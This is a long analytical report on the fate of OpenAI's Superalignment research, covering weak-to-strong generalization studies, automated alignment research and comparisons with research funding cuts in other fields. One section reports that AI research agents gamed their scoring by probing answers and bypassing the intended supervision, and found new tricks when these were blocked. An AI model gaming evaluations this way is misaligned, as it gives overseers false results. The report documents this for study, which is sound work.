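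The new arrangement had an unsettled start. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Heidecke, Achiam, Agarwal and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left that summer. It also cites a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were in a messy reorganisation. A source told Axios that the executive departures overall were an overdue removal of weak leaders, but was not speaking specifically about the safety staff.

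This doesn't mean that OpenAI has stopped working on alignment. In his September 2026 essay on keeping increasingly capable systems aligned, Pachocki calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination. A chief scientist who takes the subject seriously can direct far more computing power to it than Superalignment ever received. But the same person also has to make the models more capable, so every quarter he must choose between two of his own priorities.

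In November 2026 OpenAI also announced a pilot in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on publication, conflicts of interest and disputes. The assessors work for their own organisations, which gives them some protection if OpenAI reorganises again. But their job is to assess alignment, whereas Superalignment was supposed to invent ways of achieving it, and they too can work only while OpenAI gives them access.

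### The Fast Grants

In December 2023, when the Superalignment team was already losing support, OpenAI partnered with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, to offer outside researchers $10 million through *Superalignment Fast Grants*. Schmidt's side reportedly supplied at least half. University laboratories, non-profits and individuals could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year, $150,000 fellowship, split equally between a stipend and funding for computing and other research costs.

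Like the team itself, the scheme was partly meant to draw new people into the field. OpenAI required no experience in alignment and especially wanted researchers who were new to it. Its list of funding priorities started with weak-to-strong generalization, the subject of the paper the team published the same day. The list also included interpretability and scalable oversight, which covers methods that help people judge AI outputs too complex to check unaided.

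Unlike the Future Fund, OpenAI published a new method, named it as a priority and offered newcomers money to take it up. If a funder can start a research bandwagon, this is roughly how one would expect it to do so.

Leike reported on X in 2024 that OpenAI had made 50 awards, worth $9.9 million in total, from about 2,700 applications. The acceptance rate was just under 2%, about half that of the Future Fund's open call. Twenty-five awards went to graduate students, 22 to universities, and only three to non-profits and independent researchers. Roughly half of the money was for projects on weak-to-strong generalization.

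The recipients were better protected than many of FTX's grantees, since nearly all belonged to a university and none had to fear a clawback. If Schmidt did provide half the money, that half never depended on OpenAI's budget. He and his wife also founded Schmidt Sciences, which paid for the revived benchmark prize.

The timing also helped applicants. The application page for OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* set a deadline of 18 February 2024, and the company had promised replies within four weeks. If it kept that promise, applicants knew the outcome by 17 March, two months before the news that the team had been dissolved. Papers that appeared after the dissolution acknowledge the grants, which suggests that at least some of the money arrived, but the acknowledgements don't show whether recipients got the full amount or when they were paid.

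The recipients did lose contacts at OpenAI. At least six of the 18 people credited on the scheme's announcement had left by the end of August 2024, including Leike, Sutskever, Aschenbrenner and Burns. A student who had chosen weak-to-strong generalization because OpenAI's researchers were excited about it could easily have found by the start of the autumn term that the people who had read the application had left.

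The fellowships also lasted only a year. A student whose fellowship began in September 2024 would have needed other money by the following autumn, possibly with most of a doctorate left. OpenAI had described a single application round and promised no renewals, so offering none would not have broken a commitment. It has since supported outside alignment research through a 2026 gift to the Alignment Project, a grant programme led by the British government's AI Security Institute.

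## Did the Superalignment research programme stall, move or continue?

Most of the programme's work that can be traced moved to other organisations. Leike and another former team member continued to work at Anthropic on the programme's central idea, an AI system that can do alignment research. Universities and other companies took up weak-to-strong generalization, the method that received about half of the Fast Grants money. Some of them now use it mainly to train models better or more cheaply, which was not OpenAI's main purpose.

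### The plan

AXRP's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the AI researcher that OpenAI planned to build as "trustworthy". Making it trustworthy is the difficult part, because a system that was subtly wrong or deliberately misleading could produce alignment research that looked sound but wasn't.

OpenAI therefore split the work into training the system, checking it, and testing whether the checks worked.

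| Task | Strand | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Train the system | Scalable oversight | Use AI to help people judge answers they couldn't judge alone |
| Train the system | Generalization | Study how a model trained on tasks people can judge behaves on tasks they can't |
| Check it | Robustness | Search automatically for bad behaviour |
| Check it | Automated interpretability | Search the model's internal workings for signs of trouble |
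| Test the checks | Adversarial testing | Train misaligned models deliberately and see whether the checks catch them |

The company would consider the programme a success only if its evidence convinced other machine learning and safety researchers. It also planned to share the results widely and saw making other companies' models safer as part of the job. This openness mattered later because outsiders could continue only the work they knew about.

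### A small model in place of a person

In 2023 nobody could directly test how people would supervise systems far more capable than themselves, because no such systems existed. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, got around this by putting a small language model in the place of the person. The experiment has three steps:

1. Train a small model on questions with correct answers, then have it answer a new set of questions. This model is the weak supervisor, and some of its answers are wrong.
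2. Train a much larger model, the student, on the supervisor's answers.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on the correct answers. Its score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of how well the larger model could do with perfect supervision.

Burns and colleagues then measured how far the student got from the supervisor's level towards the ceiling:

**performance gap recovered = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak score)**

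If the supervisor answers 60% of test questions correctly, the student 78% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has gained 18 of a possible 30 points, so the performance gap recovered is 0.6. The value is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor, 1 if it matches the ceiling model despite the supervisor's mistakes, and negative if it does worse than its supervisor.

The measure is less stable when the gap is small. If the ceiling in this example were 64%, one percentage point would change the result by 0.25. The measure also doesn't show which questions the student gets wrong, and a few rare errors can matter more for safety than many common ones.

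Burns and colleagues suggest that the student can outperform its only supervisor because the student is a larger model that has already learned a great deal in pre-training, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a huge body of text. A model that can write complicated code can probably also judge, to some extent, whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor's answers don't have to teach this ability, only show which of the student's existing abilities are wanted. The danger is that the student learns to copy the supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, because that is what the training rewards.

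### What OpenAI found

The experiments used a family of models related to GPT-4 that shared the same general design and pre-training data. The largest took about ten million times as much computing power to pre-train as the smallest. Burns and colleagues tested the models on 22 sets of language questions, on chess puzzles in which the model had to find the best move, and on reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot answers people will prefer.

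| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | Best improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | From about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 across the widest gap, with a confidence term |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, and above 0.4 for some small gaps | Higher when training went through two intermediate models |
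| Reward modelling | Usually about 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | About 0.1 to 0.2 higher after extra training on the chatbot conversations |

The confidence term trains the student model to favour its own answers. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a 30% chance on a yes-or-no question and the student gives it 80%. Ordinary training pulls the student down towards 30%. With the confidence term at its usual weight of one half, the training program rounds the student's 80% up to 100% and averages that with the supervisor's 30%. The student is then trained towards 65%, so its answer is still "yes". This helps when the student is right, but when it is confidently wrong, the term makes training less likely to correct the mistake.

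The reward modelling result matters most for alignment because reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method companies use to align chatbots, depends on a model of people's preferences. The student models gained least on this task, and Burns and colleagues concluded that the method would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further research.

They also saw the copying problem directly. When the gap between the models was large, accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had gone through the training data once, because it had begun to learn the supervisor's errors. Stopping training at the peak would have helped, but finding the peak required the correct answers, which nobody would have for a superhuman system. More encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them.

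Burns and colleagues called their methods proofs of concept, and none of them worked in every setting. They also gave two reasons why the experiment might be easier than the real problem:

- **Copying people may be easier than copying small models.** Future systems will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say, so they may simply learn to give the answer a human judge expects. The students in the experiment had no such practice at predicting a small model's mistakes.
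- **The students may have seen the answers.** Their pre-training text contained people's discussions of similar questions. A superhuman system may know things that no person has ever written down, and those could be harder to draw out.

As a partial check on the second problem, they used AlexNet, an older image classifier, to supervise newer vision models that had learned from images without labels. The newer models still did much better than AlexNet. This suggests that written answers aren't essential, though recognising objects in pictures isn't a superhuman skill.

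### Why other groups could take it up

Weak-to-strong generalization came with published code and a single number to improve, the kind of package that Fujimura thought helped oncogene research spread. To work on it, a researcher needs only two models of different sizes and some questions with known answers, and doesn't have to hire anyone to label data.

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Alibaba researchers Lang, Huang and Li (2026) built on OpenAI's code, kept its default settings and ran every experiment on one machine with eight graphics processors. They trained the student to estimate the chance that it could already answer a question correctly. If the estimate was above 80%, the student learned from its own answer. Otherwise it learned from the supervisor's answer, adjusted towards the answers to similar questions.

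With GPT-2, a small model from 2019, supervising a model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), they recovered these shares of the gap:

| Method | Science questions | Yes-or-no questions about a text | Everyday reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| OpenAI's confidence term | 0.61 | −0.11 | 0.27 |
| Selective use of the supervisor | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

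The selective method was best on all three, but on the yes-or-no questions it closed only 15% of the gap. The confidence term made the student worse than GPT-2 on those questions, which fits the warning in the original paper.

The selective method also needs some questions with known answers, so that the student can learn to identify which questions it can answer. Problems beyond human ability would have no known answers, so the student would have to carry this skill over from easier ones. Lang and colleagues tested this by training the skill on other kinds of questions. Accuracy on the science questions was then between 89.8% and 90.7%, compared with 88.1% for plain training. This comparison used a stronger supervisor than GPT-2. The result is a good sign, but people can answer all the questions in these tests.

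### When the student can beat the teacher

OpenAI's paper did not settle when and why the method works. Several later papers study this question mathematically, which takes far less computing power than training a large model.

Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence*, proved that the difference between the student's error and the supervisor's is at most of the order of the square root of their disagreement. A student that copies every answer therefore gains nothing. With unlimited weak labels and nothing to stop it from fitting them, the student ends up at the supervisor's level. The copying that Burns and colleagues saw is therefore not specific to their models, and methods that limit it, such as stopping training early, have a sound basis.

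Disagreement alone is not enough, since a student can also disagree with its supervisor by being wrong. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines where useful disagreement comes from. In the paper's mathematical model, the right answer is a direction in a very high-dimensional space, and training turns the student towards it. A student with no pre-training starts almost perpendicular to that direction, and noise overwhelms the training signal even if every label is correct. A pre-trained student starts much closer, and weak labels can then move it closer still, until the supervisor's consistent errors stop it.

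The remaining error includes the term 2φ²/μ², where φ measures how strongly the supervisor's errors mislead the training and μ measures how strongly the right answer pulls the student back. Halving φ would cut this term to a quarter, so a better supervisor would help a lot, even if it were still much weaker than the student.

The same group then tested the idea on real models. They took 471 versions of two public models, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B, saved at different points in pre-training, and trained each on labels from a model with about a billion parameters. Roughly the first 15 saved versions of Pythia essentially failed to beat the smaller model that supplied their labels. Later versions did better, until the improvement levelled off. This agrees with the theory, but the theory is narrow. It reduces pre-training to finding the main pattern in the data, and its strict guarantee covers only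 students that start within about 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the right answer. In simulations, the method worked from as far as about 50 degrees away.

There are also limits to how much the strong model can improve. In label refinement, a popular approach, researchers show the strong model some of the weak model's answers and ask it to write better ones. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, assume that the strong model already has several ways of answering and has to work out which one people want. The weak model's answers push it towards the right one, but they are biased, so it keeps giving some weight to wrong ones. Under these assumptions, neither refinement nor plain training on weak labels reaches the ceiling, however much data there is.

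This is consistent with OpenAI's results, because a student can beat its supervisor and still fall short of the ceiling. It also suggests that collecting more weak labels won't close the gap. Somerstep and colleagues describe a procedure that would close it in their mathematical model, so the limit comes from the two existing methods, not the problem itself. However, they say the procedure may be impractical for real tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

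### The same name for a different purpose

Some recent papers on weak-to-strong generalization are not about supervision. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Peking University, is about saving computing power. Companies improve a model's reasoning by having it attempt many problems and rewarding correct answers, which takes a lot of computing power for large models. The researchers used a small model that had already gone through this training and passed on what it had learned to a larger model.

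Copying the small model directly can make the larger one worse, because the larger one may already be better. In one test, copying lowered a larger model's score on a mathematics competition from 56.7% to about 50%. Feng and colleagues instead compared the small model before and after its training. If training raised its probability for a particular next word from 10% to 20%, the larger model is rewarded for assigning probability to that word. If training lowered the probability, the larger model is penalised. With this method, the same larger model scored 63.1%, even though the small model scored only 51.3%.

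The method saved a lot of compute. Another model went from 48.3% to 58.3% in about four hours on eight chips, or 32 chip-hours. A different team had reached a comparable score by training that model directly on 32 chips for at least a week, or more than 5,000 chip-hours. The comparison leaves out the compute used to train the small teacher, but one teacher can serve several larger models.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) uses a similar before-and-after comparison to write better training examples for a larger model. It reports an average gain of about 16.5% over the original models on instruction-following tests. Its introduction presents weak-to-strong generalization as a way to make models more capable, and its abstract calls the method "a promising pathway toward AGI". OpenAI had proposed the research so that people could keep control of such systems.

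| Work | Main purpose |
|---|---|
| Somerstep and colleagues | Supervising systems beyond human ability |
| Lang and colleagues | Supervising systems beyond human ability |
| Yao and colleagues, 2026 | Supervising systems beyond human ability |
| Yao and colleagues, 2025 | Supervision, but at a lower computing cost than rival methods |
| Feng and colleagues | Cheaper training |
| *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* | Better training |

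These six papers show that counting papers with "weak-to-strong" in the title would overstate how much superalignment research there is, but they are too few to establish how common each purpose is across the field.

A paper's introduction is also weak evidence of its purpose, since researchers can easily add a familiar phrase about superhuman AI. The experiments are better evidence. Superalignment is about what to do when reliable checking is impossible, but Feng and colleagues trained their small models on mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, so nobody had to rely on an unreliable judge.

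The two purposes were never fully separate. Burns and colleagues listed usefulness for current models as an advantage of their experiment. Techniques for cheaper training might also help with safety. For example, if people could reliably align a small model, they might use Feng and colleagues' method to pass the change on to a larger one. But someone would have to test whether good behaviour carries over to a model with abilities its teacher lacks, because mathematics scores don't measure that.

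Commercial interest probably helps the method survive, because the work no longer depends on money from people worried about AI risk. It is less help in answering the questions OpenAI's team cared about most. Researchers who want a better model have little reason to make the experiment more like the real problem, for example by using knowledge the student has never seen written down, because that would probably lower the scores.

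### The automated researcher at Anthropic

The programme's original purpose is clearest at Anthropic. In April 2026 a group including Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, both authors of OpenAI's 2023 paper, combined the programme's two best-known ideas, automated alignment research and weak-to-strong generalization. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes how they gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the job of improving weak-to-strong generalization. Each agent chose and ran its own experiments, but they shared results and code.

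Two of the human authors spent seven days adjusting four earlier methods and recovered at best 0.23 of the gap on a task of predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. They did better when each began with a different research direction, because otherwise they soon converged on a few approaches.

The score of 0.97 overstates how well the agents did. They could submit answers to the scoring system as often as they liked, so the test questions partly became practice questions. Some agents also cheated by changing a single answer and checking whether the score rose, which revealed the correct one. On a coding task, they ran the programs to see which worked instead of learning from the weak supervisor, as intended. The researchers had predicted none of this, and when they tried to block these tricks, the agents found others.

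Wen and colleagues then tried two of the agents' ideas on mathematics and coding questions. The best idea worked on both, but the other failed on coding. They also tried one idea, which had recovered 0.78 of the gap in the small experiment, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's real training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could have been chance. The researchers suspect they hadn't found a good enough way to draw out the larger model's knowledge, so the method might still do better, but a high score on small models doesn't guarantee a similar gain on larger ones.

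Anthropic followed this in August with a broader test. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) had agents work on ten known faults in small models, including deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests. For up to two days, the agents repeatedly proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip and checked the scores. The paper's measure closely resembles performance gap recovered, with a perfect score as the ceiling. The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for flattery) and 96% (for exploiting loopholes in a task). For each fault, models trained with these methods also beat the untrained models on a separate test that the agents had never seen.

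Twenty-eight people with at least a year's experience in AI safety also proposed methods, but the agents' best methods did better. The comparison was uneven because the people had up to eight hours for an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents tried between 44 and 221 methods for each fault. Chen and colleagues treat the comparison as evidence for dividing the work, with people designing the tests and agents searching for methods that pass them. They caught cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 agent runs they monitored and excluded those runs.

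OpenAI had given itself until July 2027 to solve superalignment. By the summer of 2026 a competitor had AI agents doing a useful part of an alignment researcher's job, so this part of the programme has moved and made progress. But the progress is on problems where results can be scored reliably, which Chen and colleagues chose partly because they are safer to automate. The original plan needed an automated researcher for tasks such as scalable oversight, where people have to judge whether an answer is good and their flawed judgement could let an agent's mistakes pass unnoticed.

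### Oversight, interpretability and automated checks

In the summer of 2024, after the team had disbanded, OpenAI published papers on three related techniques. One trains a model to write critiques that help people find errors in another model's work. Another, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a model's internal activity into parts that people can more easily interpret. The third, the prover-verifier game, trains a strong model to write solutions that a weaker one can check. Because research takes time to publish, these papers mostly show that OpenAI let the team's existing work be published, and they are poor evidence that it started anything new.

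Research on scalable oversight began before the Superalignment team existed, so closing the team was unlikely to end it. Burns and colleagues cite proposals from 2018 to have models criticise each other's answers or break hard problems into easier ones. In Anthropic's April experiment, one of the methods the human researchers adjusted was a version of scalable oversight that trained the student to write critiques for its weak supervisor. This was new work at another organisation, but it is a modest example because the method served as a point of comparison.

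Interpretability had other supporters, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Its tools now also appear in weak-to-strong research. One of the Anthropic agents' best methods, which recovered 0.93 of the gap, used a technique that Burns had helped develop before the 2023 paper. The method looked inside the student for a pattern that separates true statements from false ones. In the pre-training study, Yao and colleagues found that a simple reading of a model's internal activity predicted how well it would learn from a weak supervisor, and did so better than the usual measure of pre-training progress. Better scores on these tasks don't show that anyone can achieve OpenAI's harder aim of automatically searching a model's workings for signs of danger.

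Petri, a tool that Anthropic describes as automated auditing, closely resembles the plan's automated search for bad behaviour. It tries to provoke misconduct by putting a model through invented situations over several turns of conversation. Chen and colleagues used it as a final check on their agents' methods. Anthropic might well have built such a tool if the Superalignment team had never existed, so Petri is better evidence that researchers kept pursuing the question than that they continued the team's work.

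| Strand | Evidence of new work | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Automated alignment researcher | Anthropic, with two of the original researchers | Migrated |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | Universities, Alibaba, ByteDance and Anthropic | Migrated, partly to a new purpose |
| Scalable oversight | Critique training at Anthropic | Migrated at least in part |
| Interpretability | Universities and Anthropic | No sign of a stall; it already had other supporters |
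| Automated search for bad behaviour | Petri | Active at Anthropic, perhaps independently |

### What only a large laboratory could test

OpenAI's computing power wasn't very important for much of the research on weak-to-strong generalization. Theory needs little hardware, and Lang and colleagues used one machine. Even the $18,000 agent experiment would have been affordable for some students, since the research money in a Fast Grants fellowship would have paid for about four such runs.

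Public models such as Pythia and OLMo even have one advantage over GPT-4 for outside researchers, because their developers released versions saved throughout pre-training. Yao and colleagues needed these versions to show when a student becomes able to beat its supervisor.

The size of the gap is harder to reproduce, which matters because the widest gaps most resemble people supervising a superhuman system. OpenAI could compare models that shared the same general design and data but differed in pre-training compute by a factor of up to ten million. The follow-up experiments often use much closer pairs, such as models with one billion and seven billion parameters, or half a billion and four billion. Researchers can widen the gap by pairing models from different developers, as Lang and colleagues did, but those models also differ in design and training data, so it is difficult to tell how much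 of the result comes from size.

OpenAI's methods worked worst on its private data about which ChatGPT answers people preferred. Because outsiders don't have that data, they can't check directly whether newer methods have fixed the problem. They can test the methods on public preference data, but that may be easier.

Using the same small public models, a university group could have found the method Anthropic tried on Claude Sonnet 4, recovered 0.78 of the gap and published a success. To learn that the method made no clear difference to that commercial model, the group would have needed access to the model and to Anthropic's preference data and training system.

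## What do other sciences show about funding that is suddenly cut?

Alignment research has had only two large funding withdrawals, and neither has a control group of similar researchers who kept their funding. An FTX grantee who left the field in 2023 might have left anyway, since many people try a subject for a few months and move on. ChatGPT also changed everyone's prospects within weeks of FTX's collapse. Biomedical research in the United States is easier to study because it has thousands of similar grants, payroll records for the people they fund, and frequent accidental gaps in funding.

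### What a gap of a few weeks does

*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) studied the R01, the main grant that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gives to independent laboratories. An R01 usually lasts four or five years, after which the laboratory head can apply to renew it. The study covers only grants that expired between 2005 and 2018 and were then renewed. For about a fifth of them, the new money started more than 30 days after the old money ended, sometimes because Congress passed the budget late or the first application failed. The median gap among these was 88 days.

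These are mild cases. The NIH judged every project worth continuing and eventually paid for all of them.

Tham and colleagues used records of grant payments at 33 research universities to list everyone a laboratory had paid in the year before its grant expired, from the professor to the technicians. They then used tax and unemployment-insurance records to find where those people worked in later years and what they earned. The sample has about 4,200 people in 600 laboratories with one R01, and 13,500 people in 1,200 laboratories with several.

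The method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes in two groups to separate the effect of a funding gap from ordinary turnover. In single-grant laboratories whose money arrived on time, the share of staff with no US job rose from 4.2% the year before the grant expired to 12.3% five years after. That rise of 8.1 percentage points is ordinary turnover. If staff in the interrupted laboratories would otherwise have seen the same rise, anything beyond 8.1 points is the effect of the gap. For example, if their share rose from 4.2% to 15.3%, an increase of 11.1 points, the effect would be 11.1 − 8.1 = 3 points.

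Tham and colleagues found that interrupted funding raised the share of staff with no US job by roughly 3 percentage points. The effect appeared immediately and lasted at least five years. They call this an increase of almost 40%, dividing the 3 points by the 8.1-point rise. Relative to the 12.3% of continuously funded staff who had no US job after five years, the increase is closer to a quarter.

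| Group | Extra chance of having no US job | Earnings of those who kept working in the US |
|---|---|---|
| All staff, one R01 | 3.0 points | About 20% lower |
| Professors | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers | 6.1 points | About 20% lower |
| Other staff, such as technicians | 2.6 points | About 34% lower |
| All staff, several R01s | No clear effect | Little change |

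People without a US job may be working in another country. The 2020 census suggests that about half of the extra people without US jobs had left the country, including about 70% of the students and postdoctoral researchers among them. Most were also not publishing, but that is weaker evidence that they had left science, because many junior researchers publish nothing in a given year even when funded.

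Earnings fell, although they could have risen if the gaps had pushed people into better-paid industry jobs. The people affected also moved between universities more often. The 20% figure covers only those who had US earnings every year, so it could be too high or too low, depending on who dropped out of the sample. Including everyone roughly doubles the fall, but that estimate counts people working abroad as earning nothing.

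Several checks count against the explanation that weaker laboratories were simply more likely both to suffer a gap and to lose staff. The two groups had followed similar paths before the grants expired, and the interrupted single-grant laboratories had published more, about 12 papers a year compared with 9. Tham and colleagues also compared laboratories that had resubmitted their applications the same number of times, a rough guide to how reviewers rated them. In that comparison, the effect on employment was almost unchanged at 3.2 points, and the fall in earnings was slightly smaller.

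Laboratories with several grants offer the best check on whether the funding gaps themselves drove people out. If the real cause was a hidden weakness in laboratories that had gaps, people should have left the ones with several grants too, but their staff were unaffected. This is probably because a professor with a second grant can pay salaries from it until the first one resumes. Many FTX grantees were probably more exposed than the staff of a single-grant laboratory, since the Future Fund had looked for people other funders didn't know, and some grantees had no university to support them.

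Gaps of 30 to 90 days raised the probability of having no US job by 4.5 percentage points, while longer gaps raised it by only 1.1 points, which could be chance. If running out of money were the only cause, longer gaps should have had a larger effect. Tham and colleagues suggest that universities can't cover even a short gap. Uncertainty may also matter, because nobody in the laboratory knows during a gap whether it will last one month or six. One laboratory head told them about a technician who had taken another job before the money arrived. A quick decision may therefore matter as much as a large budget for an emergency scheme like those after FTX's collapse.

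### The American grant terminations of 2025

In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled or froze thousands of federal research grants. Oliveira, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed the NIH cuts from February to August of that year in *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers’ demographic groups*. According to CIDRAP's *Women, early-career investigators hit hardest by 2025 NIH grant cuts* (2026), they found that 2,291 grants were terminated and another 1,534 were frozen partway through, and that the cuts fell disproportionately on women and on early-career researchers.

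Most of the NIH grants that the US government disrupted have been restored. *Scientists Scramble for Private Cash in Response to Fresh Funding Turbulence* (Deng, 2026) cites an estimate by Grant Witness, a group that tracks federal grants, that the government had disrupted nearly 5,800 NIH grants since March 2025. Court orders and settlements had helped restore about 4,550 of them, or 78%. That leaves about 1,250, close to the 1,392 terminated grants, with $539 million unspent, reported in the Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration*, which uses government data from April 2026. The National Science Foundation, which funds most other sciences, also cancelled grants, with a loss of about $693 million according to Grant Witness' *NSF Report for Week of Mar 23, 2026* (2026).

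Researchers themselves reported a much worse picture. In a survey of nearly 1,000 NIH grantees by the news site STAT, 35% had got all their funding back, 26% some of it and 27% none, according to Healthcare Brew's *A year into funding cuts, where do NIH researchers stand?* (2026). The Partnership to End Addiction adds that the 35% describes people whose grants the government had cut or delayed, as of the end of 2025. The survey therefore covers an earlier date than Deng's article and a wider range of problems. People who had lost money may also have been more likely to reply.

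Laboratories did not return to their earlier state when their grants were restored. More than a quarter of the STAT respondents had laid off staff, and more than two in five had cancelled planned research. Chemistry World's *US researchers are advising students not to enter academia* reports a Boston Globe survey of 367 NIH grantees in Massachusetts, in which a third had laid off workers and more than one in six had lost researchers to institutions abroad. WGLT (2026) carried an interview with the head of a Harvard laboratory who had to let go almost all of his more than a dozen employees. He tried to help them find other jobs, and had given up hope of getting the grant back.

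Nobody seems to have counted how many of the stopped projects found another funder. Deng describes an oceanographer in San Diego, Bradley Moore, who covered delays in his federal money with royalties and gifts from companies. He kept his research going, but his team shrank from 18 people to 12, and he hired one postdoctoral researcher instead of his usual four. Peter Stone, a computer scientist in Texas, was seeking money from Lockheed Martin, Honda and several foundations. Healthcare Brew's interviewees warned that foundations often want work on a particular disease and that companies avoid early-stage research, so a project that moves to a new funder may have to change its aims.

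This didn't show in the NIH's total spending. According to its parent department, the agency provided $27.17 billion in the year to September 2025, more than the year before. Open Philanthropy's higher funding bar in 2023 could also have caused losses that didn't show in total spending. A field's total funding can therefore look healthy while many of its researchers are losing support.

Funding cuts also harm people who never get to join a laboratory. Deng reports that 55 major research universities admitted 15% fewer doctoral students in autumn 2026 than a year earlier, the second large cut in a row. The people who would otherwise have been admitted won't appear in any survey of grantees, just as the list of FTX's awards omits everyone who would have applied to the Future Fund in 2023.

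The cuts were so widespread that researchers who kept their grants also became cautious, so they are a poor control group. Before the cuts, Tham and colleagues argued that larger shocks probably do more harm than the short delays they had measured. The layoffs are consistent with that view, but nobody can yet give a figure for the cuts' effect that is comparable to the 3 points.

### MacArthur leaves nuclear security

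Grant records are more useful for tracking people than for tracking research directions, which may continue with different people. The MacArthur Foundation's exit from nuclear security more closely resembles what happened to AI safety, because a small field lost one of its main private donors.

MacArthur had supported nuclear security work since the 1980s. *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, from the Arms Control Association, lists research and advocacy centres, university programmes and some grassroots projects among MacArthur's recipients. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, put its giving at about $15 million a year between 2014 and 2020, about a third of the roughly $47 million from all private donors. MacArthur estimated its share to be higher, at around 45% of philanthropic money for non-profit groups. Both shares are below the 57% of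 AI safety funding that came from Open Philanthropy in 2024.

Unlike FTX's grantees, the MacArthur Foundation's nuclear security grantees had long notice that their funding would end. The foundation announced in early 2021 that it would stop funding the field in 2023, according to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*, and it set aside $30 million for final grants. The programme had always had a time limit, and the foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World* explains that a review had concluded it would not reach its goals in time.

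Even so, the final grants came to $30 million over three years, or $10 million a year, a third less than before. The MacArthur Foundation's *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity* also describes splitting the funding between transitional support for old work and new projects, including a research network to challenge the theory of nuclear deterrence. A group that MacArthur had supported for years could therefore begin to lose money before the end date.

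The main replacement was Longview Philanthropy, which planned to give about $10 million a year through a programme co-led by Carl Robichaud, formerly the nuclear programme officer at the Carnegie Corporation. On Toma's figures, the field's annual funding would still fall from $47 million to $42 million, starting in 2024. She thought these numbers understated the harm of MacArthur's exit. MacArthur had given large, flexible, multi-year grants, and several of the organisations it supported had few other major donors. A new donor giving two-thirds as much might choose different groups and leave some of MacArthur's former grantees with nothing.

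Toma was very confident that the exit would cause a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain", but she was appealing for new donors and wrote while MacArthur was still paying. There is less evidence from after the exit. *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down* (Inside Philanthropy, February 2024) reports grantees' view that, of the four fields MacArthur was leaving within a few years, nuclear security faced the most acute problems because it had so few other donors. Grantees also said that MacArthur's staff had helped some of them find other money. There seems to be no count of the groups that closed or the experts who left, so Toma's forecast is plausible but unproven.

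People had nearly three years' notice to look for new donors, but there were few to find. Toma still saw an opportunity for the field. Donors sometimes keep a weak organisation alive for years out of habit or loyalty, and she thought some groups should merge or close.

### British AI research after the Lighthill report

AI research itself had a famous funding withdrawal half a century ago. According to McCarthy's *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, the Science Research Council was the main funder of science at British universities. Its exact share of British AI funding is unclear but was probably well above MacArthur's share of nuclear security funding. In the 1960s, a large council grant helped set up Edinburgh University's Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception. By the early 1970s, the council had begun to doubt that the field was producing the promised results, according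 to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025).

The council asked James Lighthill, a mathematician best known for his work on fluids, to review AI, a subject in which he had no background. He spent 39 working days on the review and submitted it in 1972. He was most critical of research that tried to connect practical automation with the study of the brain, such as building general-purpose robots. The council published his report in early 1973 with replies from AI researchers.

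*What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) shows that the council had steered this supposedly independent report from the start. If the council already wanted to move its money, the report may have been written partly to justify a decision it would have made anyway. Donald Michie, the leading AI researcher at Edinburgh, was writing a response by August 1972, so he had some warning. But a few months of argument about a report didn't tell him when his funding would end, and he couldn't easily turn to another British funder of the same size.

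People have long treated Lighthill's report as a major cause of the slowdown in British AI that followed, later known as an "AI winter". Its effects are hard to separate from those of quarrels at Edinburgh, which were bad enough that the university considered moving one research group to a new department. Lighthill defended his report in November 1982, writing that the changes after it had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish", with Michie moved to the sidelines.

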